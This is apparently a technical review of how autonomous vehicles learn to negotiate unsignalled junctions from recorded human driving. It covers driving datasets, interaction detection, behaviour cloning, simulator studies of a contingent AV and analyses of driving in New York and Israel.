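# Learning how autonomous vehicles should interact with drivers from recorded human driving

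## Recorded encounters between drivers and the models built from them

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle that drives itself, on the road or in a simulator. Engineers can write rules for much of what it has to do, such as keeping to its lane, stopping at red lights and leaving a gap to the car in front. Rules help less when two drivers want the same piece of road at the same time and must settle who goes first, as at merges, roundabouts and junctions without traffic lights. People routinely settle this with small changes of speed and position. Researchers record these encounters and use the recordings to train models that predict how one driver will respond to another, or that drive a car much as people do.

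Suppose two cars on crossing roads reach an unsignalled four-way junction at nearly the same moment. Usually the first to arrive goes first, and in a tie the driver on the right does, but each driver has to judge whether it was a tie. Driver A is about to go but eases off the accelerator to look. Driver B takes the slowing as an offer and starts to cross, so A brakes. If B had hesitated half a second longer, A would have gone and B would have braked. In *Modeling Social Situation Awareness in Driving Interactions*, Alalouf Klein, Sandhaus and colleagues (2024) studied pairs of drivers at junctions because the right of way there is unclear.

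At a junction without signals, driver A slows and creeps forward, driver B starts to cross because A has slowed, and A stops because B has started. A recording of A alone would show a car stopping for no visible reason, and a recording of B alone would show a car crossing as if it had priority, so an explanation of what either driver did has to include both. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes this as continuous feedback between the drivers and contrasts it with a junction with signals, where the light explains why one driver goes and the other waits.

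### Encounters, contingent behaviour and familiar behaviour

The most widely used definition of an interaction between road users comes from *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020). It starts from a "space-sharing conflict", in which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to be in the same place at the same time in the near future. An interaction occurs when at least two of them behave in a way that the observer can interpret as influenced by that conflict, meaning that the behaviour would have been different or absent without it. If a pedestrian waits at the kerb while a driver passes at constant speed without a glance, there is no interaction, because only the pedestrian has adapted. There would be one if the driver had seen the pedestrian and then deliberately looked away to show that the car would not yield.

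An *encounter* is any situation in which two road users may soon need the same piece of road and can influence each other, even if only one of them does, or neither. *Contingent behaviour* is driving that depends on what the other driver has just done. *Familiar behaviour* is driving that local drivers recognise as normal.

A car can be contingent or familiar without being both. One that stops abruptly whenever another vehicle moves within fifty metres is contingent but not familiar. One that always pulls out after the usual local pause and at the usual local acceleration, whoever is coming, is familiar most of the time but never contingent. Familiar driving can also be unlawful. Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *INTERACTION Dataset*, filmed a crowded seven-way roundabout in the United States where some entering drivers force their way in against the rule, and drivers already on the roundabout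 mostly expect this and are ready to react. Lawful driving can also seem strange. Wang and colleagues give the example of an AV that rigidly waits three seconds at every stop sign, leaving the people around it to wonder why it does not move.

### Ways of recording drivers

Nearly all recordings reduce traffic to trajectories, which record each vehicle's position, speed and heading over time. Some are filmed from above, such as the Next Generation Simulation recordings (NGSIM), which the US Department of Transportation made in 2005 and 2006 with cameras on tall buildings. Its two California highway sites supply 90 minutes of traffic over stretches of 500 to 640 metres. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) warn in *The highD Dataset* that NGSIM's raw trajectories contain collisions that never happened and accelerations that make no physical sense.

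The highD dataset was recorded by a drone hovering beside German motorways near Cologne. It covers 16.5 hours and 110,000 vehicles, with a position error of about one pixel, or ten centimetres on the road. The camera covers some 420 metres, so the median vehicle stays in view for only 13.6 seconds, and the highD team flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm. Drivers on a motorway mostly follow one another and sometimes change lanes. Zhan and colleagues wanted harder cases, so they used drones and traffic cameras to record eleven roundabouts, junctions and merges in the United States, China, Germany and Bulgaria, choosing busy places and rush hours. Their INTERACTION dataset also covers about 16.5 hours, with some 40,000 vehicles, and includes near-collisions and one slight collision.

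An overhead camera records every vehicle in the scene without drivers noticing it, but the trajectories leave out where a driver was looking, whether anyone waved, and whether the queue behind was honking, which Zhan and colleagues mention as one of the pressures that make drivers rash. Markkula and colleagues think that, in some encounters, telling mutual adaptation from coincidence can require eye-movement data. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* that most driving logs also carry no label for what a driver meant to do or why.

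Cars fitted with sensors record far more traffic. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known collection, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. It holds more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or 574 hours, from six US cities. It gives the position, size, heading and velocity of surrounding vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists ten times a second, along with a map and the state of the traffic signals. Road users are missing from the data whenever they were hidden from the sensors or out of range. If a driver brakes for a cyclist the sensors missed, the driver may appear to have braked for the recording car.

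Such a dataset also centres on an unusual vehicle. Krajewski and colleagues point out that people can often recognise a test car by its external sensors and may drive differently around it, and that the test driver knows about the recording. Test drivers are typically trained employees with good reason to be careful, so a model that learns from the test car may learn to drive more cautiously than the public does. One remedy is to separate encounters that involve an AV from those that do not, as *A Comparative Conflict Resolution Dataset Derived from Argoverse-2* does for conflicts at unsignalled junctions.

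A simulator shared by two people offers more detail and control than recordings of real traffic, but the traffic is virtual. Alalouf Klein and colleagues recruited 85 dyads (pairs of drivers recorded while interacting) and used headsets to put each pair in the same virtual town, which ran on the open-source software StrangeLand. The system logged head and hand movements, steering, pedals, turn signals and speed, and the researchers could ask each driver after every junction what they had noticed about the other. The sample was small and narrow. Most participants were under 35, about half knew their partner, and motion sickness ended the session for nine pairs. People may also drive more boldly in the simulator than on the road because a virtual crash can't hurt them.

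Near-crashes are rare in all the natural recordings, so Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues staged them in a moving-base simulator at the University of Leeds for *The COMMOTIONS Urban Interactions Driving Simulator Study Dataset* (2023). Either a car waiting at a side road pulled out when the participant was three or four seconds away, or an oncoming car flashed its headlights as if to give way and then accelerated. They collected 160 observations from 80 drivers. Because the other car followed a script, these data show how a person responds in an emergency but not how two people resolve one together.

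### Picking encounters out of traffic

Most driving doesn't involve interacting with a particular driver, so researchers have to search recordings for the moments that do. For two vehicles whose paths meet, Zhan and colleagues estimate the time each needs to reach the meeting point by dividing its distance to that point by its current speed. They count the pair as interacting if the two times are ever within three seconds of each other. For example, a car 20 metres away at 10 metres per second needs two seconds, and another 45 metres away at 15 metres per second needs three, so the pair qualifies with a difference of one second. At stop signs, where everyone stops anyway, they instead check whether a vehicle waits longer than three seconds. They found 13,375 interacting pairs in the INTERACTION dataset using these rules.

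Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *InterHub*, extended the idea to groups of vehicles and applied it to four large datasets. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Convert all the recordings to one format.
2. At each moment, project every vehicle five seconds ahead at its current speed, and mark two vehicles as in conflict if their projected paths cross and they would reach the crossing less than three seconds apart.
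3. Link the conflicts into chains, so that if A conflicts with B and B with C, all three belong to one group.
4. Calculate the smallest total of speeding up and slowing down, summed over the group, that would clear every conflict. This number, in metres per second squared, is the intensity of the interaction.
5. Start the event when the intensity first passes a threshold and end it when it last does, allowing for short lulls in between.

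In one example from the Waymo data, two cars meet at a junction with a third following, and an acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared would be enough to keep them apart. When a fourth car arrives, the required acceleration rises to about 2, then falls as the cars pass their crossing points one by one.

The search found 65,399 events, lasting an average of 1.13 seconds. Only about 3 per cent of the scenarios in the source datasets contained an interaction between two vehicles, and about 1 per cent contained an interaction among three or more. A model trained on all the scenarios would therefore learn almost entirely from driving in which no driver had to respond to another.

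The size of that fraction depends heavily on the definition. Feng and colleagues searched the same Waymo collection and found 905,026 segments, while Jiang and colleagues had found 28,666. Most of the difference comes from car-following, which Feng and colleagues include, but even without it they have about 124,000 segments, more than four times as many. Both methods find vehicles whose paths come close in space and time, which is evidence that the drivers could have affected each other. Neither method tests for influence in the sense that Markkula and colleagues intended. A recording cannot show whether one driver would have driven differently had the other not been there.

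### From a recording to a model that drives

A *policy* is a rule, often a neural network, that maps the current traffic situation to a driving action. Building one from recordings begins with choosing its inputs. For the two cars at the junction, these might be each car's distance from the crossing and its speed over the last second. If the other car's movements are not among the inputs, the policy cannot learn to respond to them, however much data is used. If the human driver was reacting to a hand wave that the inputs don't include, fitting will link the reaction to whatever input happened to change at the same time.

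The next choice is which action to predict, which can range from the acceleration over the next tenth of a second to a whole path. In a demonstration on their American roundabout, Zhan and colleagues gave a network the map and the states of the surrounding vehicles and had it produce the car's future positions.

*Behaviour cloning*, the simplest way to fit the policy, adjusts it until its actions are as close as possible to those the human took in the same recorded situations, for instance by minimising the average squared difference. When half the drivers in an encounter go and half yield, however, the action with the smallest squared error is the average of the two, a slow creep that few of them chose. Wang and colleagues warn that an AV wavering between yielding and passing confuses the people around it and can cause accidents. Many models avoid the average by giving several possible actions,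 each with a probability.

Finally, the policy drives, and its own actions affect which situations it faces next. Small errors can lead it into situations that the human drivers never entered, a problem known as covariate shift. *Reinforcement learning* can replace or supplement copying human drivers. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the result, and shifts towards actions that lead to higher rewards.

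Each person in a recorded dyad is both a driver choosing actions and the other driver whom someone else must anticipate, so a model of this kind can either forecast what the other car will do or serve as the AV's own policy. A forecast leaves the decision to a separate planner, which can prepare for more than one outcome. Zhan and colleagues tested such a planner on an AV about to enter the roundabout while another car approached that might or might not leave by the next exit. The forecast probability that it would leave was 0.626. The planner kept the AV accelerating for the next half second, with a backup plan that would bring it to a full stop if the other car stayed in the roundabout. When a policy chooses the AV's action directly, there may be no later stage to correct a bad guess, and other drivers have to respond to the result.

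### Testing on recordings and testing by driving

An *open-loop test* compares a model's output with a recording, without letting the output change what happens next. In forecasting tests on the Waymo data, the model receives one second of traffic and predicts the following eight. *MotionLM* (2023), a paper on one such forecaster, describes the format for encounters, in which the model makes six joint predictions for a labelled pair of road users and gives each a weight. A common score is the average distance between the recorded positions and the closest prediction. Jiang and colleagues ran a leading forecaster, MTR, on the full Waymo test set and on the 1,000 most intense interactions. The average error was 0.75 metres on the full set and 0.92 metres on the intense interactions, and the share of forecasts that ended too far from the truth rose from 19 to 36 per cent. This suggests that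 good scores on ordinary traffic are a rather poor guide to how well a model predicts encounters.

Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, and they measure roughly the right thing for a forecast. But they can make a policy look worse or better than it is. A policy may score badly for yielding where the recorded driver went, even if yielding was sensible. Another may score well at every recorded moment but drift out of its lane once it is no longer reset to the human's path.

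A *closed-loop test* lets the model drive, so each action changes the situations it meets later. Tongji University in Shanghai organised the OnSite challenge of 2023 and 2024, in which driving programs had to complete set tasks and earned points for safety, efficiency and comfort. Jiang and colleagues examined the ten best programs across more than 700 encounters. As interactions became more intense, average scores tended to fall and more programs failed to finish. The meaning of this result depends on whether the other vehicles reacted to the program under test, which the paper does not specify.

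Tests of autonomous vehicles (AVs) often use *log replay*, in which the other vehicles repeat their recorded paths whatever the tested vehicle does. Zhan and colleagues used it in their roundabout test, taking the circulating car directly from the dataset. A replayed car moves as a human drove it but does not respond to the AV. If the AV brakes harder than the original driver did, the car behind may hit it. If the person in the recording gave way to the original driver, the replayed car also gives way to the AV, even when the AV has done nothing to prompt it. Zhan and colleagues consider replay more suitable when the other vehicles' movements do not depend on the tested car, for example when it lacks the right of way or the other drivers are ignoring it.

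## An intersection car trained on pairs of human drivers

Instead of using log replay, researchers can have a person drive the other car. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) put 50 drivers, one at a time, in a virtual-reality simulator where each met a computer-driven car at junctions without traffic lights. In some trials, the car decided when to go using a neural network trained on recordings of two people negotiating such junctions. In others, it either always yielded or never yielded. After every encounter, the drivers rated how closely the car's behaviour resembled normal traffic and how hesitant, relaxed and stressed they had felt. Yang and colleagues knew of no earlier controlled study of how a car that responds to drivers affects them.

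### The simulator and the recorded pairs

The training data came from StrangeLand, the simulator in which Alalouf Klein and colleagues recorded their 85 pairs of drivers. Goedicke, Zolkov and colleagues (*Strangers in a Strange Land*, 2022) built it to compare driving in different countries, so it had to be cheap and easy to carry. Two gaming laptops each run a headset, a steering wheel and pedals, and a router connects the laptops. A set for two people costs about $2,500, and everything except the laptops fits in one large suitcase.

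In the original version, a sensor on the headset tracks the driver's hands. Drivers see their own hands on the virtual wheel and, once the cars are within 20 metres of each other, the other driver's head and hands, so one can wave the other through. Buildings at the corners of the intersection keep the drivers from seeing the whole road too early. Goedicke and colleagues mostly used yield signs because stop signs vary more from country to country. They kept the buildings and cars identical at both sites, which made the simulation somewhat less realistic, because four-way stops are common in the United States but unusual in Israel, where drivers are more used to traffic circles.

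Of the 85 pairs, 43 drove in New York and 42 in Israel. The two drivers in each pair sat side by side, but nobody told them explicitly that they were in the same virtual world. Each pair drove through twelve scenarios, seven of them at intersections, in about 40 minutes. The experimenters held each car at a red light one block from the junction and turned both lights green at the same time, so that the two cars would arrive together. After that, the drivers could do as they liked.

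Alalouf Klein and colleagues questioned participants after each junction, and the answers give some idea of what the drivers were responding to. Ninety per cent of participants correctly agreed about how the other car's speed had changed, but only 22 per cent correctly agreed about who had the right of way. Turn signals were of limited help because many people signalled and then drove straight on. A network trained on these recordings therefore learns how drivers settled who would go first, which may differ from what the law required.

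Yang and colleagues credit their training data to a dataset that Sandhaus and colleagues deposited in a public repository in 2024. *Characterizing Cultural Differences in Naturalistic Driving Interactions*, by DiPirro, Sandhaus and colleagues, draws on the same study. It describes 85 dyads, with the same split between countries and the same nine withdrawals, and directs readers to the same deposit.

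Yang and colleagues do not say which recordings they used, so it is unclear whether the network learned from drivers in both Israel and the United States. DiPirro and colleagues searched the data for junction encounters in which the two cars interacted, and kept 211 from Israel and 169 from New York. A network trained on all of these would have had slightly more Israeli examples, although everyone who later tested the car lived in New York City. Yang and colleagues expect their model to do worse in another driving culture, but this is only weak evidence that they trained it on New Yorkers alone. The choice of recordings could matter, because DiPirro and colleagues found that the two groups drove differently, especially when turning.

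### How the car decides and how it moves

All three cars in the experiment run on a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a few modes, such as yielding or proceeding, and changes mode when a set condition is met. The car that uses the network, which Yang and colleagues call the contingent model, works as follows:

1. On the approach, it matches the human driver's speed so that both cars reach the junction at about the same time.
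2. As it gets near, the program passes the current situation to the network, which predicts which car will cross first.
3. If the network's output is against crossing, the car keeps slowing down and the program consults the network again as the situation changes.
4. Once the output favours crossing, the car drives through, with a standard formula setting its acceleration.

Yang and colleagues describe the network's output only as a decision to yield or go. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), who later analysed the same trials in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, report that the network predicts who will cross first.

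Suppose both cars are 20 metres from the junction and the human driver slows down. If drivers in the recordings who slowed at that distance usually went second, the network will probably predict that the AV goes first, and the AV will go. If the human keeps their speed, the prediction may change, in which case the AV will slow down. This is behaviour cloning of a single choice between going and waiting, so the network avoids averaging the two into a slow creep. However, a car that keeps slowing while it waits for a favourable prediction could still look hesitant.

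Neither paper describes the network's architecture or lists its inputs. Broaddus and colleagues write that the decision depends on the state of both vehicles, which suggests positions and speeds. Yang and colleagues released their code, which appears to be in IRL-CT's public repository *Driver-AV_Development*. The repository explains that the simulator sends data about the current encounter to a separate program, which runs the trained model and returns its predictions, but its introductory page does not list the inputs or describe the architecture. It is therefore unclear whether the car could respond to a wave, which the simulator records but the network may never receive.

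The formula that moves the car is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which engineers use for adaptive cruise control and traffic simulation. It gives a car's acceleration from its own speed and the gap to any car ahead:

$$
\text{acceleration} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],
\qquad
s^* = s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}
$$

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ the speed it would choose on an empty road, *a* its maximum acceleration and *s* the gap to the car ahead. The desired gap, *s*\*, combines a minimum distance *s*₀, a time gap *T*, and an allowance for closing on the car ahead, which depends on the closing speed Δ*v* and a comfortable braking rate *b*. The car accelerates less as it approaches *v*₀, and brakes when the actual gap is too small compared with the desired one.

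Yang and colleagues do not report the values they used, so the following ones are only illustrative. A car is travelling at 6 metres per second and has a desired speed of 12, with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 2 metres per second squared, *T* = 1.5 seconds and *s*₀ = 2 metres. With nothing ahead, the last term disappears and the acceleration is 1.5 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or about 1.4 metres per second squared. If another car is 12 metres ahead and moving at 4 metres per second, the desired gap is 2 + 9 + 3.5 = 14.5 metres, which is more than the actual gap. The acceleration becomes 1.5 × (1 − 0.06 − 1.45), or about −0.8 metres per second squared, so the car brakes gently.

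The IDM formula has no term for a vehicle on a crossing road, so the decision to yield must be made separately. The never-yield car makes no such decision. After matching speeds, it applies the IDM at once and drives through. The always-yield car slows down, tries to hold a low, constant speed up to the edge of the junction, and then applies the IDM. All three cars therefore accelerate through the junction by the same rule, so if drivers prefer one of them, it is probably because of when it slows down and when it goes.

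All three also match the human driver's speed on the approach, so even the two artificial cars are contingent for part of the encounter. Matching makes meetings more likely, but it can also remove a signal, because an AV that is still matching speeds will slow down when a driver slows to let it go ahead. The drivers in the recordings had no such control over their timing, so the network may face approaches that were rare in its training data, which is a mild case of covariate shift.

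### What fifty New York drivers reported

Yang and colleagues recruited 56 licensed drivers in New York City. Six stopped because of motion sickness, leaving 50 with an average age of 27. After a practice drive, the researchers told the drivers they would meet AVs. Each driver then met all three cars, which looked identical, in each of four layouts. The drivers completed these twelve trials in random order and took off the headset after each one to fill in a questionnaire.

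In three of the four layouts, the cars approached on crossing roads. Either both went straight, both turned left, or the car from the right turned left while the other went straight. In the fourth, they came from opposite directions and both turned left. Yang and colleagues chose these four from 27 possible layouts because they produced the most conflicts over space in pilot tests, so the results apply to encounters where one car usually has to give way. In the crossing-road layouts, half the participants had the right of way over the AV.

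The analysis covers the 544 of 600 trials in which drivers said they had noticed the other car. On a familiarity scale from 0 to 10, where 10 meant exactly like the real world, they gave the contingent car an average of 8.27, the never-yield car 7.41 and the always-yield car 7.30. The contingent car's lead over each of the others was statistically significant but small, as the type of car accounted for only roughly 4 per cent of the variation in ratings (eta squared = 0.036). The other two cars still seemed fairly normal to most drivers, with median scores of 8, compared with 9 for the contingent car.

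Drivers rated hesitance, relaxation and stress on five-point scales. The table gives the contingent car's average rating minus that of each alternative, so a negative number for stress means drivers found the contingent car less stressful. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that the type of car explains, after excluding variation explained by the other factors in the statistical model.

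| Rating | Compared with always-yield | Compared with never-yield | Partial eta squared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hesitance | −0.39 | +0.02 | 0.025 |
| Relaxation | +0.55 | +0.90 | 0.180 |
| Stress | −0.49 | −0.78 | 0.151 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the 0.02 difference in hesitance. Drivers were about as sure of what to do with the never-yield car as with the contingent one, though they disliked meeting the never-yield car much more. Yang and colleagues had predicted that the contingent car would cause less hesitance than both alternatives, and they accept that the result supports only half of this prediction. Each car's effect on hesitance also varied with the layout and who had the right of way, while the effects on relaxation and stress were more consistent.

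The interviews help explain the pattern. Thirty-four drivers commented on the never-yield car; 20 called it aggressive and 15 called it reckless. The researchers asked those who had reacted strongly whether they recognised such driving. All but two said they did, and that they expected to meet it regularly in New York. One driver, who reached a junction first but saw the never-yield car go through anyway, reported being very hesitant, very unrelaxed and very stressed, yet gave the car 10 out of 10 for familiarity. Another driver, however, thought the car's firmness made the decision easy, with "not a lot of mental power needed".

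Twelve drivers commented on the always-yield car, mostly because they could not tell what it would do. It moved slowly without stopping, and one person waited until it went. Another called it "pushy aggressive", like people who inch forward to hurry others through a junction. It reminded a third driver of stand-offs with Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco. Drivers said little about the contingent car, and when asked, they tended to say it was fine or comfortable. Yang and colleagues take the lack of comments as a further sign that the car's behavior felt familiar.

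The drivers also explained how they usually decide whether to yield. Forty-six mentioned who arrives first, 36 mentioned where the other car is turning, and 30 mentioned its speed. Only four mentioned the rule that the driver on the right goes first in a tie. Most believed instead that a car turning left should give way to one going straight, whichever side it comes from. An AV that applied the official rule strictly could surprise many of them.

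### Contingent, familiar or just decisive

Yang and colleagues conclude that AVs should respond to other drivers in familiar ways. Their results make a good case for the particular car they built, but it's harder to say which of its properties the drivers liked, because the car that responded to them was also the one that seemed most familiar. The experiment had no car that responded in an unfamiliar way, such as one that gave way whenever the human sped up and went whenever the human slowed, but always after a strangely long pause. It also had no car that repeated a human's movements from another encounter, which could look familiar without responding to the driver. With those two cars, the researchers could have changed one property while holding the other roughly constant.

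The existing ratings suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. Drivers found the always-yield and never-yield cars about equally familiar (the 0.11-point difference was far from significant), but they found the never-yield car clearly more stressful and less relaxing. Some drivers found it familiar because they had met aggressive people before. An engineer who aimed only for familiar behaviour could therefore copy habits that drivers complain about.

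The contingent car might also have done well because it yielded more often than the never-yield car and less often than the always-yield car. Counts from Broaddus and colleagues help test this explanation. The never-yield car crossed first in 185 of 195 trials, the contingent car in 84 of 200 and the always-yield car in 48 of 199. Drivers didn't find the always-yield car the most relaxing, as they should have if they simply preferred a car that let them go first. The contingent car went first more often than the always-yield car and still scored better, which suggests that choosing the right moments to yield mattered, or that the contingent car made its choices clearer.

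Clarity is a serious alternative explanation. The always-yield car is a poor example of yielding because it creeps towards the junction and then enters whether or not the human has gone. It crossed ahead of the human in nearly a quarter of the trials. A considerate driver would normally yield by stopping, or at least by slowing enough to make the offer obvious. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how people would feel about a car that always gave way clearly.

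A useful comparison would be a car that chose at random, before each encounter, whether to stop firmly or go firmly. It would act decisively but without responding to the driver. If drivers liked it as much as the network's car, the training data would have added little beyond a clear decision. If they preferred the network's car, as seems likely when the random car pulled out in front of someone who had arrived first, that would be better evidence that responding to the driver matters. A car driven by a second person would also have been a useful comparison, and StrangeLand was built for that. Without it, nobody knows whether a familiarity score of 8.27 is close to what a human driver would get.

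The counts of which car went first at least support the claim that the contingent car behaved differently in different situations. When both cars went straight, it crossed first in 18 of 25 trials if it came from the right and in 6 of 25 if it came from the left. This agrees with the official rule, which few drivers mentioned, but the rule may not be the cause. Where traffic keeps to the right, a car coming from the right has less distance to travel before the two paths meet. The human driver's choices also affected which car went first, so the counts cannot show what the network alone had learned.

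The statistical analysis has some weaknesses. For familiarity, Yang and colleagues pooled all 544 ratings and used a test that treats them as independent, although each person gave about eleven and ratings from the same person tend to be similar. If some people generally give higher scores than others, pooling adds noise and can hide a difference between cars. Pooling can also make a difference look more certain than it is if people differ in how they react to each car. For the other three ratings, they used a better model that allows each person a different average, but it still assumes that switching cars changes everyone's ratings by about the same amount.

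Excluding trials in which the driver did not notice the AV could also affect the comparison. It removed 26 trials with the always-yield car but only 12 with the contingent one. The numbers are small, and a driver who never saw the car could hardly rate its behaviour. Still, if the way a car moved affected whether drivers noticed it, the remaining trials are not quite a fair sample of encounters with each car.

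The differences in stress and relaxation are still hard to dismiss, because they are fairly large and appeared in all four layouts. But they are feelings reported by mostly young New Yorkers in a simulator. The paper does not analyse how the participants drove, although the simulator recorded it.

### Response maps from the same trials

Broaddus and colleagues used those recordings to describe how people responded to each car. They fitted a *response map*, a function that gives one driver's action from the recent movements of both vehicles. The idea comes from game theory, where a response map usually gives a player's best reply to the other player's action. Broaddus and colleagues estimated what drivers actually did, without assuming it was the best reply.

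They use a linear formula:

$$
u_h(t) = w_h \cdot x_h(t) + w_{av} \cdot x_{av}(t) + b
$$

The output *u*ₕ is the human driver's acceleration or braking, scaled from −1 to 1. The lists *x*ₕ and *x*ₐᵥ contain the positions of the human's car and the AV over a three-second window that ends half a second before the action, to allow for reaction time. Each coordinate has a weight in *w*ₕ or *w*ₐᵥ, and *b* is a constant. With 20 recordings a second and two coordinates for each car, there are roughly 240 weights. Broaddus and colleagues choose them to minimise the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions, much as in behaviour cloning, but they use the formula only to describe drivers.

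Suppose that moving the AV's recent path one metre farther from the junction raises the predicted action by 0.02. Moving it ten metres farther would then raise the action by 0.2, enough to turn light braking at −0.1 into light acceleration at +0.1. Broaddus and colleagues draw a map by keeping the human's path fixed, shifting the AV's recent path to different places around the junction, and colouring each place by the predicted action.

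They fitted separate maps for each type of car, each layout and right-of-way arrangement, and each order of crossing. Of the 42 possible groups, they kept the 31 they judged to have enough data. They excluded all seven groups in which the driver crossed before the never-yield car, because this rarely happened. The exact selection is a little unclear, because the paper lists one layout as excluded but then reports errors for it.

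Nineteen of the 31 maps show the braking and acceleration one would expect. In one, the contingent car has the right of way and crosses first. The human driver is already slowing when the map begins and brakes as the contingent car enters the junction, 1.8 seconds later. By 3.6 seconds the driver is waiting with neither pedal pressed. At 7.2 seconds the contingent car leaves and the driver accelerates. Broaddus and colleagues do not describe the other twelve maps as a group, so it's hard to know whether they show unusual driving or a poor fit.

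The cars differ most clearly in two layouts. When both cars approached on crossing roads and turned left, and the AV went first although the human had the right of way, the maps for the contingent and always-yield cars show the driver braking as the AV came close. The map for the never-yield car shows the driver accelerating instead. Broaddus and colleagues explain that this car passed so quickly that the driver could expect the way to be clear.

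In the second case, cars from opposite directions both turn left. With the always-yield car, drivers accelerated early, braked and waited, then accelerated again. With the other two cars, they gave way from the start. One might expect drivers to start and then stop if they took the car's slow approach as an offer to yield and then saw it keep coming. This behavior fits the interviews well and is evidence from drivers' pedal use that the always-yield car misled them. Broaddus and colleagues call the responses to the three cars significantly different, but they support this by comparing maps and do not report a statistical test.

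They checked each map by leaving out one trial at a time, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the one left out. The average squared error was below 1 in every group, against a possible maximum of 4. That standard is easy to meet because actions run from −1 to 1, so a formula that always predicted zero, meaning neither pedal, could never have an error above 1. Most groups had much lower errors, but two with few trials had errors of 0.63 and 0.59.

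A linear map also limits the responses the model can represent, because moving the AV a metre in a given direction always changes the predicted action by the same amount, wherever the AV was before. Real drivers may brake hard for a car just short of their path and hardly react once it is just past. A linear formula can approximate this only through the positions that led up to each moment. Broaddus and colleagues accept this limitation because linear formulas need less data, are easier to interpret, and let engineers study stability with established methods. They leave the stability analysis for later.

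Dividing the trials by who crossed first is also a problem because it partly produces the finding that drivers brake as the AV crosses. If the AV went first, the human must usually have slowed or waited. Such a map can describe how a driver yields, but an AV approaching the junction needs a prediction of whether the driver will yield, which the map can't provide. The division also makes it harder to compare cars. Only a minority of people let the always-yield car go ahead, and they may have been more cautious than those who let the never-yield car through.

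The weights may also mix up the two drivers' influence on each other. On the approach, the AV copies the human's speed, so its position partly reflects what the human did a moment earlier. If the human tends to keep braking once they have started, the AV's slowing will help predict the human's next action even if the human never looked at it. A regression on recorded positions can't fully separate this from a real response. Varying the AV's speed at random during the approach, independently of the human's, would help, because any consistent change in the human's driving after those variations would be a response to the AV.

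## Driving norms in New York and Haifa

The intersection car may have learned from drivers in both New York and Haifa, where the Israeli pairs took part. If the two groups drive differently, a network that copies both could learn a style that is normal in neither place. The same move can also mean different things in different countries. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* that British drivers expect a car on a motorway slip road to speed up, while in Germany slowing down is clearly preferred. Two quick flashes of the lights mean thank you in Hungary and are a warning in Italy. The review draws partly on blogs and expert opinion, so it is better for suggesting differences than for measuring them.

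### The same junctions in two cities

DiPirro and colleagues tried to measure the difference using the junction encounters they had picked from the shared simulator's recordings. They sorted these by junction layout, city and which car arrived first, which gave 28 groups of 8 to 25 encounters. Each recording starts when both cars are within 25 metres of the centre of the junction and ends when the first car leaves it. They stretched or squeezed the recordings to 200 time steps each to compare them point by point.

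Comparing averages can hide a lot. A group in which half the drivers rush and half crawl has the same average speed as a group of moderate drivers. DiPirro and colleagues therefore used *conditional distribution embeddings*, which describe a group by how closely its members resemble any given trajectory. The similarity of two trajectories *x* and *y* is exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2σ²), which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are very different. The width σ sets how quickly similarity falls off. The distance between two groups, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is then

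$$
\text{distance}^2 = \text{similarity within } P + \text{similarity within } Q - 2 \times \text{similarity between } P \text{ and } Q,
$$

where each similarity is an average over all pairs. If trajectories from the same city have an average similarity of 0.6 and trajectories from different cities 0.4, the squared distance is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4. If the city makes no difference, all three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero.

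The main analysis measured how far each group was from a computed baseline, a smooth and efficient drive through the junction. DiPirro and colleagues then looked more closely where the two cities' distances from the baseline differed more. In a layout where the two cars' paths merged, Israeli drivers who arrived first in one of the positions accelerated more slowly through the turn than New Yorkers did. When the other car led, New Yorkers braked for longer, presumably because they had approached faster. In two layouts with crossing paths, Israeli drivers made sharper turns. This was visible only when the turning car arrived first, because otherwise the recording ended before the turn did. DiPirro and colleagues suspect traffic law is the reason for the sharper turns. They write that drivers in Israel turn left only when oncoming traffic is stopped, whereas New Yorkers often have to find a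 gap.

To test the distances, they shuffled trajectories between the two cities 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled distance was at least as large as the original. Only one of the 20 p-values they report is below 0.05, about what chance would produce. They attribute this to the small size of the groups, and point out that two groups can be equally far from the baseline in different directions. So they also compared the cities directly, found distances between 0.36 and 0.44 for the cars' paths, and interpreted these as distinct differences.

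However, group size alone nearly reproduces those numbers. Every trajectory has a similarity of 1 with itself, and the averages within each group include these self-comparisons. With *M* trajectories in one group and *N* in the other, the self-comparisons contribute 1/*M* + 1/*N* to the squared distance even if no two drivers are alike. One comparison had 14 New York trajectories and 10 Israeli ones, so the contribution is 0.171. Its square root is 0.414, the same as the reported distance. In all eight direct comparisons of paths, the reported distance is within 0.02 of the value calculated this way.

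The method apparently treated almost every trajectory as unlike every other, including those from the same city. A larger σ might have revealed a difference between the cities. The distances give little support to the conclusion that culture matters more than individual variation at junctions with turns. The differences in average braking and turning may still be real, but DiPirro and colleagues did not test them separately.

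### Drivers as feedback controllers

In *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression* (2025), DiPirro, Devonport and colleagues studied one layout from the same recordings, in which cars from opposite directions both turn left. They modelled the driver of the car that arrived first as a feedback controller, a rule that adjusts the car's motion in response to measurements, as a thermostat adjusts the heating in response to room temperature. The rule's inputs are the sideways and lengthways distances between the cars, and the driver's sideways and lengthways distances from a computed ideal turn. Its outputs are acceleration and rate of turning. Each of the four inputs has a weight, called a *gain*, for each output, making eight gains.

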